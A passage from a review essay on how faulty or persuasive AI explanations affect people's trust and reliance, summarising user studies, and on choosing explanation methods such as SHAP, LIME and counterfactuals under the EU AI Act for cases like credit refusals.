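The same paper describes two experiments with deliberately wrong explanations. In one, people identified birds with an AI's help, and the wrong explanations made them less accurate, especially if they weren't experts. In the other, people identified architectural styles, and the wrong explanations made them less accurate both during the task and when they did it alone afterwards. Both experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether trust changed.

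In *Can You Explain That?* (2019), players tried to find a secret picture by asking an AI questions about it. Wrong explanations could make them disbelieve a correct answer and lose the game. Correct explanations alone did not improve their results compared with having none. But when most of the AI's answers were wrong, players did much better with explanations than without, apparently because these helped them notice which answers were doubtful.

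An unconvincing explanation is useful if the answer it supports is wrong. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) makes this point about language models, whose explanations of wrong answers can either reveal the mistake or make the answer more persuasive. In that study, people who trusted the AI more did worse at the task.

### The effect of having any explanation

In a 1978 experiment that Papenmeier and colleagues recount, people agreed to a request more often if it came with a reason, and an empty reason worked nearly as well as a real one. This stopped being true when agreeing had bigger consequences.

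Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, looked for a similar effect with 308 American adults. The participants answered hard questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an AI called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance to control whether each one was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations.

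ChatGPT wrote the explanations, which were paragraphs arguing for the answer. They did not describe how a model had reached it, so the experiment provides no evidence about faithfulness. But they are the kind of explanation that most people now get from AI.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
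| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Agreement with wrong answers was high because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot.)

Explanations raised readers' agreement with both right and wrong answers. The rise was smaller for wrong answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. When responses cited no sources, explanations of right answers scored 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers scored 5.51.

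Several later studies found similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people got no better at telling right advice from wrong. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The physicians who read chest X-rays with boxed regions also took about as long to agree with wrong advice as with right advice.

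Explanations don't always increase over-reliance. In a fact-checking study described in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants over-relied no more with explanations than without them, perhaps because they could also see the evidence.

The evidence that explanations raise stated trust is weaker than the evidence that they raise agreement. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. Squared, that means explainability would account for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The results varied between studies far more than chance would produce. The analysis didn't separate good explanations from poor ones, so the average can't show how a poor explanation affects trust.

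What people are asked to rate may explain some of that variation. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, with one of six kinds of support. Among the 18 people who got text explanations, ratings of the system's reliability rose from 4.7 to 5.6, while ratings of trust fell from 5.2 to 4.9, a change that could be due to chance. Ratings from the 18 people who got visual explanations followed the same pattern. Across all six groups, there were 203 cases in which the AI was wrong and the person had already found the right answer. People abandoned the right answer in 94 of them.

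### When readers notice a fault

Three of the 12 explanations supporting wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment contained contradictions. For example, Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half.

People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. With no explanation, they agreed about 73% of the time. The contradiction roughly cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect, but people still accepted the wrong answer most of the time.

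Kim and colleagues did not plan these contradictions in ChatGPT's text, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in some other way, such as being easier to reason about. But the result fits what participants wrote afterwards, when 19 of them mentioned contradictions as a reason for disagreeing with Theta.

Many people miss faults of this kind. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read reasoning with planted errors. They detected the errors about half the time when the wording was hedged or neutral, and significantly less often when it was confident. Tone did not clearly affect how much they agreed with the reasoning or said they trusted it, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

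How often a poor explanation misleads people also depends on their experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where an AI's wrong suggestion differed from someone's first choice. With text explanations, people with no experience of AI switched to the wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, and experienced people 36.9%. The experienced group switched most often when shown bar charts, at 59.0%. A designer who tested explanations only on experienced colleagues would therefore underestimate how often the text misled newcomers.

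In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checking facts with an AI's help said they used logical fallacies in its explanations to judge whether to trust its verdict. People who made more use of the underlying evidence also trusted the AI less. But some had checked the evidence because they already distrusted the AI. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The link therefore doesn't show that the evidence lowered their trust.

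There is moderate evidence that a visible fault lowers reliance. When Papenmeier and colleagues deliberately introduced a fault, stated trust fell with only one of their three models. The evidence that contradictions affect reliance comes from only three questions.

### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested a kind of explanation that deliberately argues against the answer, which gives readers a contradiction to notice.

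In the study, 125 high school graduates judged an AI's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough science to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. They were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw one kind of explanation: the model's full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

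The paper's main measure is:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Someone who accepted everything would score 50%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
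| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments create false trust, but by their own measure, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. They suggest that this group couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Full reasoning, which they warn against, made people accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones.

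Two-sided explanations had the best score. They cut the acceptance of wrong answers by about 7 points compared with no explanation, but the standard error of that difference is also about 7 points, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The idea is promising, but a larger study would have to confirm it.

The participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found the full reasoning helpful in 56.5% of cases and the one-sided argument helpful in 83.0%, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards and it was less closely linked to the AI's actual process.

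When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Poor explanations seem to have lowered people's trust and made their judgments more accurate, but people may also have called the reasoning unhelpful because they already doubted the answer.

### Visual puzzles and verbal arguments

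The same kind of explanation can help with one task and fail with another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with science and engineering students who were paid for correct answers.

In the first study, seeing an explanation made 27 students more confident but not more accurate. They solved visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer, then fell to 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed with the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 with the explanation.

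In the second study, 100 students in five groups each solved ten puzzles. Four of the groups had help from an AI that was wrong on four of the ten. When the AI was wrong, students who also read a language model's explanation rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probability the AI gave to each option.

That gap is large, but it comes from 13 corrections out of 80 in one group and 30 out of 80 in the other. The differences across the four groups just missed statistical significance (p = .055). The groups also faced different mistakes, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and the written explanations, while a specialised puzzle-solving network supplied the probabilities. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that fluent explanations make errors harder to notice.

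The third experiment reversed the ranking. Another 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from ChatGPT-5. Again, four of the AI's ten answers were wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
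| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. No other group did. (The paper reports identical test statistics for corrections and for accuracy, probably through a copying mistake, so the significance of the corrections alone is less certain.)

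Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem. Readers can check an argument about an LSAT passage against the passage itself, but they have to translate a paragraph about shapes back into a picture. The probabilities were also less informative here, because the model was often nearly certain of its wrong answers. But the model, the explanations and the task all changed between the experiments, so the results don't show which change made the difference.

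### Explaining only when trust is too low or too high

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied when an AI gave an explanation. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

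Trust strongly predicted whether doctors then accepted the AI's diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

In one version, the AI explained its answer only when someone's trust had fallen to 4 or below. The explanations reduced under-reliance at those moments by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, compared with never explaining. Giving the same explanations every time helped less and made the doctors less accurate. In another version, the AI gave reasons why it might be wrong whenever trust was above 8, which reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%.

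Some of this benefit may come from slowing people down. Participants had to wait 15 seconds before they could act on advice with a supporting explanation, and a 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. But the delay can't be the whole reason, because showing an explanation with every problem should then have worked at least as well, and it didn't.

The results suggest that explanations can correct trust that is too low or too high, if the system can detect which it is. Here it could because people reported their trust after every problem, which few would tolerate in daily use.

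### When the model's errors come to light

The participants in that experiment learned the correct answer every time, so they could lose trust in an AI that misled them. Users often don't get this feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people took advice from an AI over repeated conversations. Participants adjusted to the quality of the advice only if they learned the right answers. Otherwise, an AI that was always wrong persuaded them as much as one that was always right.

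People become less confident in a model after they discover its mistakes. In the tweet experiment, where participants could compare the model's labels with their own, stated trust without highlights was 3.0 for the best model and 2.0 for the worst. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users lost trust after even minor errors, however well those errors were explained.

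This evidence concerns wrong outputs. The effect on trust is less clear when the output is right but someone finds out that the explanation was false, because none of these experiments tested that. CK's dispute with the credit agency is closer to that situation, but nobody measured her trust. A lender might lose its customers' confidence if a newspaper revealed that its letters had left out the postcode.

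### Whether explanations can calibrate trust at all

Afroogh and 48 co-authors argue that post-hoc explanations of complex models can't match users' trust to how trustworthy a system is. A faithful explanation of a large neural network is too complicated for most users to follow. Simplifying it enough for them means leaving out or distorting much of what the network does, which gives them a false sense of understanding. The paper cites a study in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones.

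They propose that experts test and certify a system's outputs instead. They compare such a system to paracetamol, which people have used safely for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it works.

Certification would help people decide whether to use a system, but it would be less help in judging a single output. If a certified system is right 80% of the time, a loan officer still needs some way to tell which recommendations are wrong, and a refused applicant still needs to know why they were refused in order to contest the decision.

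The argument also depends on the assumption that an explanation must describe the whole model to be worth having. A counterfactual explanation, for example, can be useful without describing the whole model.

According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations rarely help people make better decisions because they don't help people verify whether the AI is correct. If they are right, explanations that people can check should work better.

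The best evidence for this is Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which links to sources, shown without an explanation, reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. The links were real and mostly accurate, which users can't always count on. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may also have been more careful to begin with.

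The LSAT result also suggests this, since the students had the passage in front of them. The evidence so far suggests that checkable explanations can help people catch errors, though people still miss many.

### The lack of studies over time

A poor explanation might raise trust at first, then lower it once the mistakes it helped to hide have caused trouble. Afroogh and colleagues expect this pattern. If they are right, poor explanations could lower trust in deployed systems, as is commonly claimed, even though many short experiments find the opposite.

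None of the studies above gave users of a deployed system better or worse explanations and followed them for months. The typical participant in Kim and colleagues' experiment finished in about 15 minutes, and Palod and colleagues planned for theirs to take 20. Srinivasan and Thomason tracked trust over 30 problems, which is long for this field, but in a single sitting.

Companies have records of real use over much longer periods. These show what people typed, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines how users question language models in real conversations, notes that they leave people's private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. A company could try to infer trust from behaviour, but Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of doing this with their own data, where they knew the true ratings, and none reliably showed when someone's trust was low or high.

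## Choosing methods under the EU AI Act and by general procedures

Researchers chose the explanations compared in the trust experiments, but a company has to choose its own method. In the EU, that choice will soon have to satisfy another law, the AI Act, which requires explanations from organisations that make or use "high-risk" AI systems, such as credit scoring. The Act doesn't name an explanation method.

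### Three duties to explain

Sovrano and colleagues divide the Act's requirements into three layers. The provider is the company that develops a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Part of the Act | Who has the duty | What they must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Technical documentation of the system's design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability |
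| Articles 13 and 14 | Provider | Instructions on the system's purpose, capabilities and limits, how to interpret its outputs, and how people should oversee it |
| Article 86 | Deployer | "Clear and meaningful explanations" to affected people of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

A lender that built its own scoring model has all three duties. A lender that uses a vendor's scores must explain refusals to applicants using whatever the vendor has told it about the model. Article 86 also covers systems that only support a human decision, whereas the GDPR right that CK used concerns fully automated decisions.

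The Act was due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed the date for some uses. According to National Law Review, these include credit assessment, which now has until 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, which probably include programs that read chest X-rays. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to 150 million euros may use a simplified form for the technical documentation.

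The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up the bodies that will supervise and assess these systems.

The new dates apply to the chapter containing Articles 11, 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, so people may already formally have this right. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is doubtful whether an applicant refused credit could use it before then.

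### Scoring methods against the Act

Sovrano and colleagues turn these duties into a score between 0 and 1 for each explanation method. They focused on methods that work with black-box access and that at least 10 of 30 recent surveys discussed. Ten methods made the list. Besides LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots, it includes:

- Anchors, which finds a short rule under which the model nearly always repeats its decision
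- DiCE, which searches for several different counterfactual explanations
- CEM, which finds what had to be present in the input, and what had to be absent, for the model to give its output
- RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to help extract if-then rules

The calculation first gives a score of zero to any method that can't supply a local explanation of a decision that has already been made, because Article 86 requires one. A partial dependence plot scores zero because it describes the model's average behaviour and isn't tied to any particular decision.

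The methods that remain have marks from 1 to 5 for properties in three groups: faithfulness, robustness and simplicity. Each property has a legal weight, λ, of 1 if the authors read the Act as requiring it, 0.75 if it is preferable and 0.5 if the Act requires it only in part. The score for a group is:

sum of (λ × mark / 5) / sum of λ

The final score is the average of the groups that matter for the duty in question. The table shows the marks for Article 86.

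| Property | Weight | SHAP | LIME | Anchors | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only features that had an influence | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Leaves out no feature that had an influence | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Stays the same after small changes | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resists manipulation | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Is short | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| **Score** | | **0.80** | **0.40** | **0.68** | **0.67** |

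SHAP gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for simplicity:

(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80

For LIME, the same steps give:

(0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.40

Without the filter, partial dependence plots would score 0.58 and rank above LIME, even though a plot of average behaviour can't show why the lender refused a particular applicant.

The paper lists SHAP, Anchors and RuleSHAP as the three best methods for Article 86. It leaves out DiCE and CEM, although they tie with RuleSHAP at 0.67 under the paper's own formula. A reader might conclude that counterfactual explanations, which the CJEU suggested for CK, are a poor choice under the AI Act.

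### How far to trust the score

The result depends mostly on the marks, which are matters of judgement. Sovrano and colleagues used ChatGPT for initial estimates, then reviewed the literature and changed every estimate. The marks are meant only for comparing these ten methods.

SHAP's maximum score for faithfulness is hard to reconcile with the impossibility theorem. In the earlier income example, SHAP gave income a score of zero for a model whose output rose steadily with income. A reader would think income had no influence. The zero could be defended as a correct answer to a narrower question, which is how far this applicant's income moved the output from the baseline average. But Article 86 is for people who have been refused something, and they are unlikely to read it that way.

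If SHAP's two marks for faithfulness were 3 instead of 5, it would score 0.67 and fall just behind Anchors. The paper's sensitivity test of the rankings varied only the legal weights, by up to 0.2. This could not have changed SHAP's score for Article 86, because SHAP's marks within each group are identical.

Averaging also lets high marks on other properties offset a failed requirement. Anchors comes second although it has the lowest possible mark for stability, which the authors treat as mandatory. Its search is partly random, so the same applicant could get a different rule each time the lender ran the program. A stricter version might require at least 3 for every mandatory property. Only SHAP and RuleSHAP would pass, and the lender would lose counterfactual explanations. That would be too strict for the toy score, where anyone can work out the counterfactuals by hand and get the same answer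 every time.

Giving each method a single score also hides how its performance varies with the model. In the FinRegLab and Stanford study, LIME did little better than chance on the larger models but beat SHAP on one of the two tests of the logistic regression.

The scores are not percentages of compliance either, although the paper at one point suggests reading them that way. The lowest mark is 1 out of 5, so a method with none of the required properties would still score 0.20. Elsewhere, the authors warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance.

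SHAP ranks first for all three duties, scoring 0.84 for the instructions and 0.76 for the technical documentation. A lender that followed the ranking would use SHAP for the regulator, the loan officer and the applicant. Sovrano and colleagues instead recommend keeping SHAP results as the main evidence and presenting them to readers as simpler rules or counterfactuals. Their ranking doesn't cover readable models used to make the decision, so it leaves out the lender's own formula, which may be the best explanation.

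### A different reading of the same Act

*XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, by Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, offers a flowchart instead of a score. The user starts with the high-risk area and the reader of the explanation, who may be the provider, the deployer, an auditor or the person affected. Arrows lead from both to six desirable properties.

If the reader is the refused applicant, the flowchart prioritizes explanations that people can check against expert knowledge and act on, because a loan is a resource. An applicant who wants to change the decision also needs an explanation that is easy to understand. The flowchart always includes faithfulness, bringing the total to four properties.

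Robustness is not among them, but Sovrano and colleagues treat stability as mandatory for the same person under the same article. The difference affects their ranking, since without the robustness group Anchors would lead with 0.85, and SHAP, DiCE and CEM would tie at 0.80.

The applicant's purpose can also change the answer. An applicant who believes the missed payment is a recording error wants to check the decision against what they know, and for this purpose the flowchart does include robustness. A lender would have to ask applicants what they want or provide for both purposes.

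Users of the flowchart have to find a method that has most of the properties and works with their model, because the flowchart doesn't name one. Krutský and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether the Act requires explanation methods of this kind.

### The refused applicant in a decision tree

*eXplego*, by Jullum, Sjødin and colleagues, presents an online tool that names a method after the user answers two to five questions. The Norwegian Computing Center and Norway's welfare administration built it for developers, and it covers 13 methods for tabular data.

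In the tool, the user first chooses whether to explain the whole model or a specific prediction, and whether to use features or training examples. For the refused applicant, the choices are a specific prediction and features. The table shows four ways to continue.

| What the user wants to know | Remaining answers | Method | Explanation for the toy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would have led to approval | Changing values, yes-or-no decision, different decision | Counterfactual explanation | An income of 4,000 euros, four years at the address, or no missed payment |
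| Which similar applicants would also get a refusal | Changing values, yes-or-no decision, same decision | Anchors | Anyone with a missed payment, an income of 3,000 euros or less, and under four years at the address |
| How the number of points responds to changes | Changing values, continuous output, features together | LIME | 10 points per 1,000 euros, 5 per year, −20 per missed payment |
| What counted against this applicant | Observed values, features together, ignoring how features depend on each other | SHAP | Income −10, years −20, missed payment −20, against the 70-point baseline |

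The choice between the counterfactual explanation and LIME depends on one answer. The lender's system produces both a number of points and a decision, so a developer who thinks of it as a scoring model could reasonably choose "continuous". The applicant would then get a list of coefficients and have to work out what would have led to approval.

The tool also does well to separate questions about the input values the model used from questions about changing them, and it recommends SHAP only for the former. This fits the impossibility theorem. A lender that used the tool for its refusal notice and again for its advice to applicants would get two different methods, which is probably right.

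The tree has no question about who will read the explanation, how much access the developer has, or whether the model is already readable. Jullum and colleagues say the tree doesn't address legal compliance or privacy.

### The same applicant in a questionnaire

*How to choose an Explainability Method* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of document, designed by a team that included researchers from the insurer AXA. An "ID card" records the technical properties of a method, such as the data it works on, its running time and how far its results depend on chance. A "needs card" records what a particular reader wants, based on a questionnaire.

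Here are some of the questions, in shortened form, with answers for the refused applicant.

| Question | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Is a readable model an option? | Yes, the lender already uses one | The lender can explain the formula itself |
| Does the reader want general insight or an explanation of one case? | One case | A global account alone is not enough |
| Does the reader want to know how to change the decision? | Yes | Include counterfactuals |
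| Must the advice be realistic? | Yes | Don't lead with two more years at the address |
| May the explanation ignore some features? | No, since the CJEU wants people to know which of their data the system used | List all three facts |
| May the lender show other people's cases? | No, they contain private data | No example-based explanations |
| May the lender disclose the model's logic? | Yes, unless it is a trade secret | Send the formula and the threshold |
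| How large can the explanation be? | A short letter | Give one or two counterfactuals |

The resulting letter gives the formula, the 30-point threshold, the three facts about the applicant and a way to reach approval. If the lender keeps the formula secret, the letter would need to give each factor's contribution instead, and the dispute over disclosure might go before an authority, as CK's did.

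Vermeire and colleagues leave the last column to an expert rather than the questionnaire, because one property of a method can serve several needs and one need can depend on several properties. Privacy, for instance, may mean hiding the model, some of its features or other customers' records. They advise the expert to write down the reasons for the choice and the needs it fails to meet. An auditor could later use that record to question the choice.

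This takes much longer than answering five questions, and two experts might fill in the last column differently. But it covers the readable model, which eXplego and the scoring method both leave out.

### Starting from the reader

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) organises the choice of method around who needs an explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. For people affected by a decision, the paper suggests counterfactual explanations in plain text or an interactive tool. Developers might get SHAP values as numbers.

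In their worked example, an imagined hospital has a model that predicts which heart failure patients will need readmission within 30 days. The hospital can run only explanation methods that need little computing power. They choose SHAP to explain the predictions to a clinician who has to respond quickly to a high-risk alert.

That choice doesn't follow easily from Dhar and colleagues' own guidance. In their table, they recommend the group of methods that includes SHAP for developers and auditors, and counterfactual explanations for clinicians. They also warn that KernelSHAP can be slow. The faster TreeSHAP might suit the hospital, but they don't specify what type of model it has. They do describe the table as a starting point and not a set of firm recommendations.

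They are more careful about who gets left out. If an explanation is designed for the clinician, the patient may get none, and a senior cardiologist may need a different explanation from an overworked junior doctor. They also point out that SHAP could list earlier hospital stays as a factor without showing that these partly reflect a patient's income.

Some readers need information that no explanation method produces. For example, an applicant who wants someone to reconsider a refusal needs to know whom to contact, which a list of SHAP values doesn't include. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, distinguishes six types of explanation in its guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020). They cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the system's impact. The regulator advises organisations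 to choose among them according to the setting, the effect on the person, the data, the urgency and the audience.

### One explanation for several readers

A lender could also compute one explanation and rewrite it for each reader. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes building it in three stages: a technical explanation, a version refined with experts' help, and a plain-language version from a language model for everyone else.

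In *Who Are You Explaining To*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this type. It takes the SHAP values for a prediction of diabetes or stroke and leaves them unchanged. One language model plans an explanation for a clinician, a patient or a data scientist, another writes it, and a third checks it and can send it back for revision up to twice. In one case, the checker rejected a draft that listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had counted against that prediction.

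The team used another language model to identify whether each text said a feature had raised or lowered the prediction, then compared the results with the SHAP values. The texts for clinicians and data scientists always agreed with the SHAP values, but those for patients agreed only 70% of the time. Texts from a single prompt that told a language model to write for a patient agreed 99% of the time. Some of the difference may come from vague wording rather than reversed directions, but vague wording would still leave a patient uninformed.

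The patient texts also changed the order of the features. On average, features a patient could change, such as body mass index, moved up 0.6 places, while others, such as age, moved down 0.3. This may help a patient decide what to do, but it gives a less accurate picture of what drove the prediction. In a US refusal notice, such a change could cause one of the main reasons to be left out.

Three other language models judged the texts. They matched every text to its intended reader and ranked the system first among 14 versions for clinicians and patients. For data scientists, it came third behind two simple prompts. The judges agreed much less about the texts for clinicians than about the others.

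Only 15 people took part in the human test, five for each type of reader, and members of the public stood in for patients. The participants rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Patients | Data scientists | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understood what influenced the prediction | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| The explanation was useful | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
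| The explanation increased my trust in the AI | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

Nobody in this test saw an untailored explanation, so we can't tell from the ratings whether tailoring helped. The clinicians' answer about trust isn't clearly encouraging either, because the diabetes model was right only 68% of the time and the stroke model 77%. Musicco and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone notice a wrong prediction.

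When one calculation leads to several texts, it is harder to trace a statement to its source. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) proposes a record that links each statement in an explanation to its evidence, its assumptions, the question it answers and its intended reader. For the statement "your income counted against you", the toy lender would record that it came from SHAP and used the 70-point baseline. Someone checking the letter could then see that the 40-point baseline would have reversed the statement. Zhong acknowledges that such a record doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful or that the reader understood it.

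### Whether a procedure leads to better choices

None of these works tests whether people who follow its procedure choose better methods than people who don't. Vermeire et al. were still interviewing potential users and planned to show them the recommended methods later. Jullum et al. describe their tool but report no user test. Krutský et al. and Dhar et al. each work through an invented example. Sovrano et al. leave trials in real organisations to future work. Musicco et al. chose SHAP in advance and then tested how to word an explanation.

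The procedures also give different recommendations for the refused applicant. The scoring method ranks SHAP first, eXplego recommends one of four methods, depending on the answers, and the questionnaire leads to the formula itself. Some of these choices must serve the applicant less well than others.

Researchers could fairly easily test a procedure by giving several teams the same model and the same refused applicants, then having some teams use the procedure while the others choose a method as they normally would. Applicants would read the explanations and try to say which of their data mattered, spot a planted error in their record, and pick a change that would lead to approval. Running the model on those changes would show which ones led to approval. The test should include a readable model, because a team that starts by comparing post-hoc methods may never consider sending applicants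 the model's formula.
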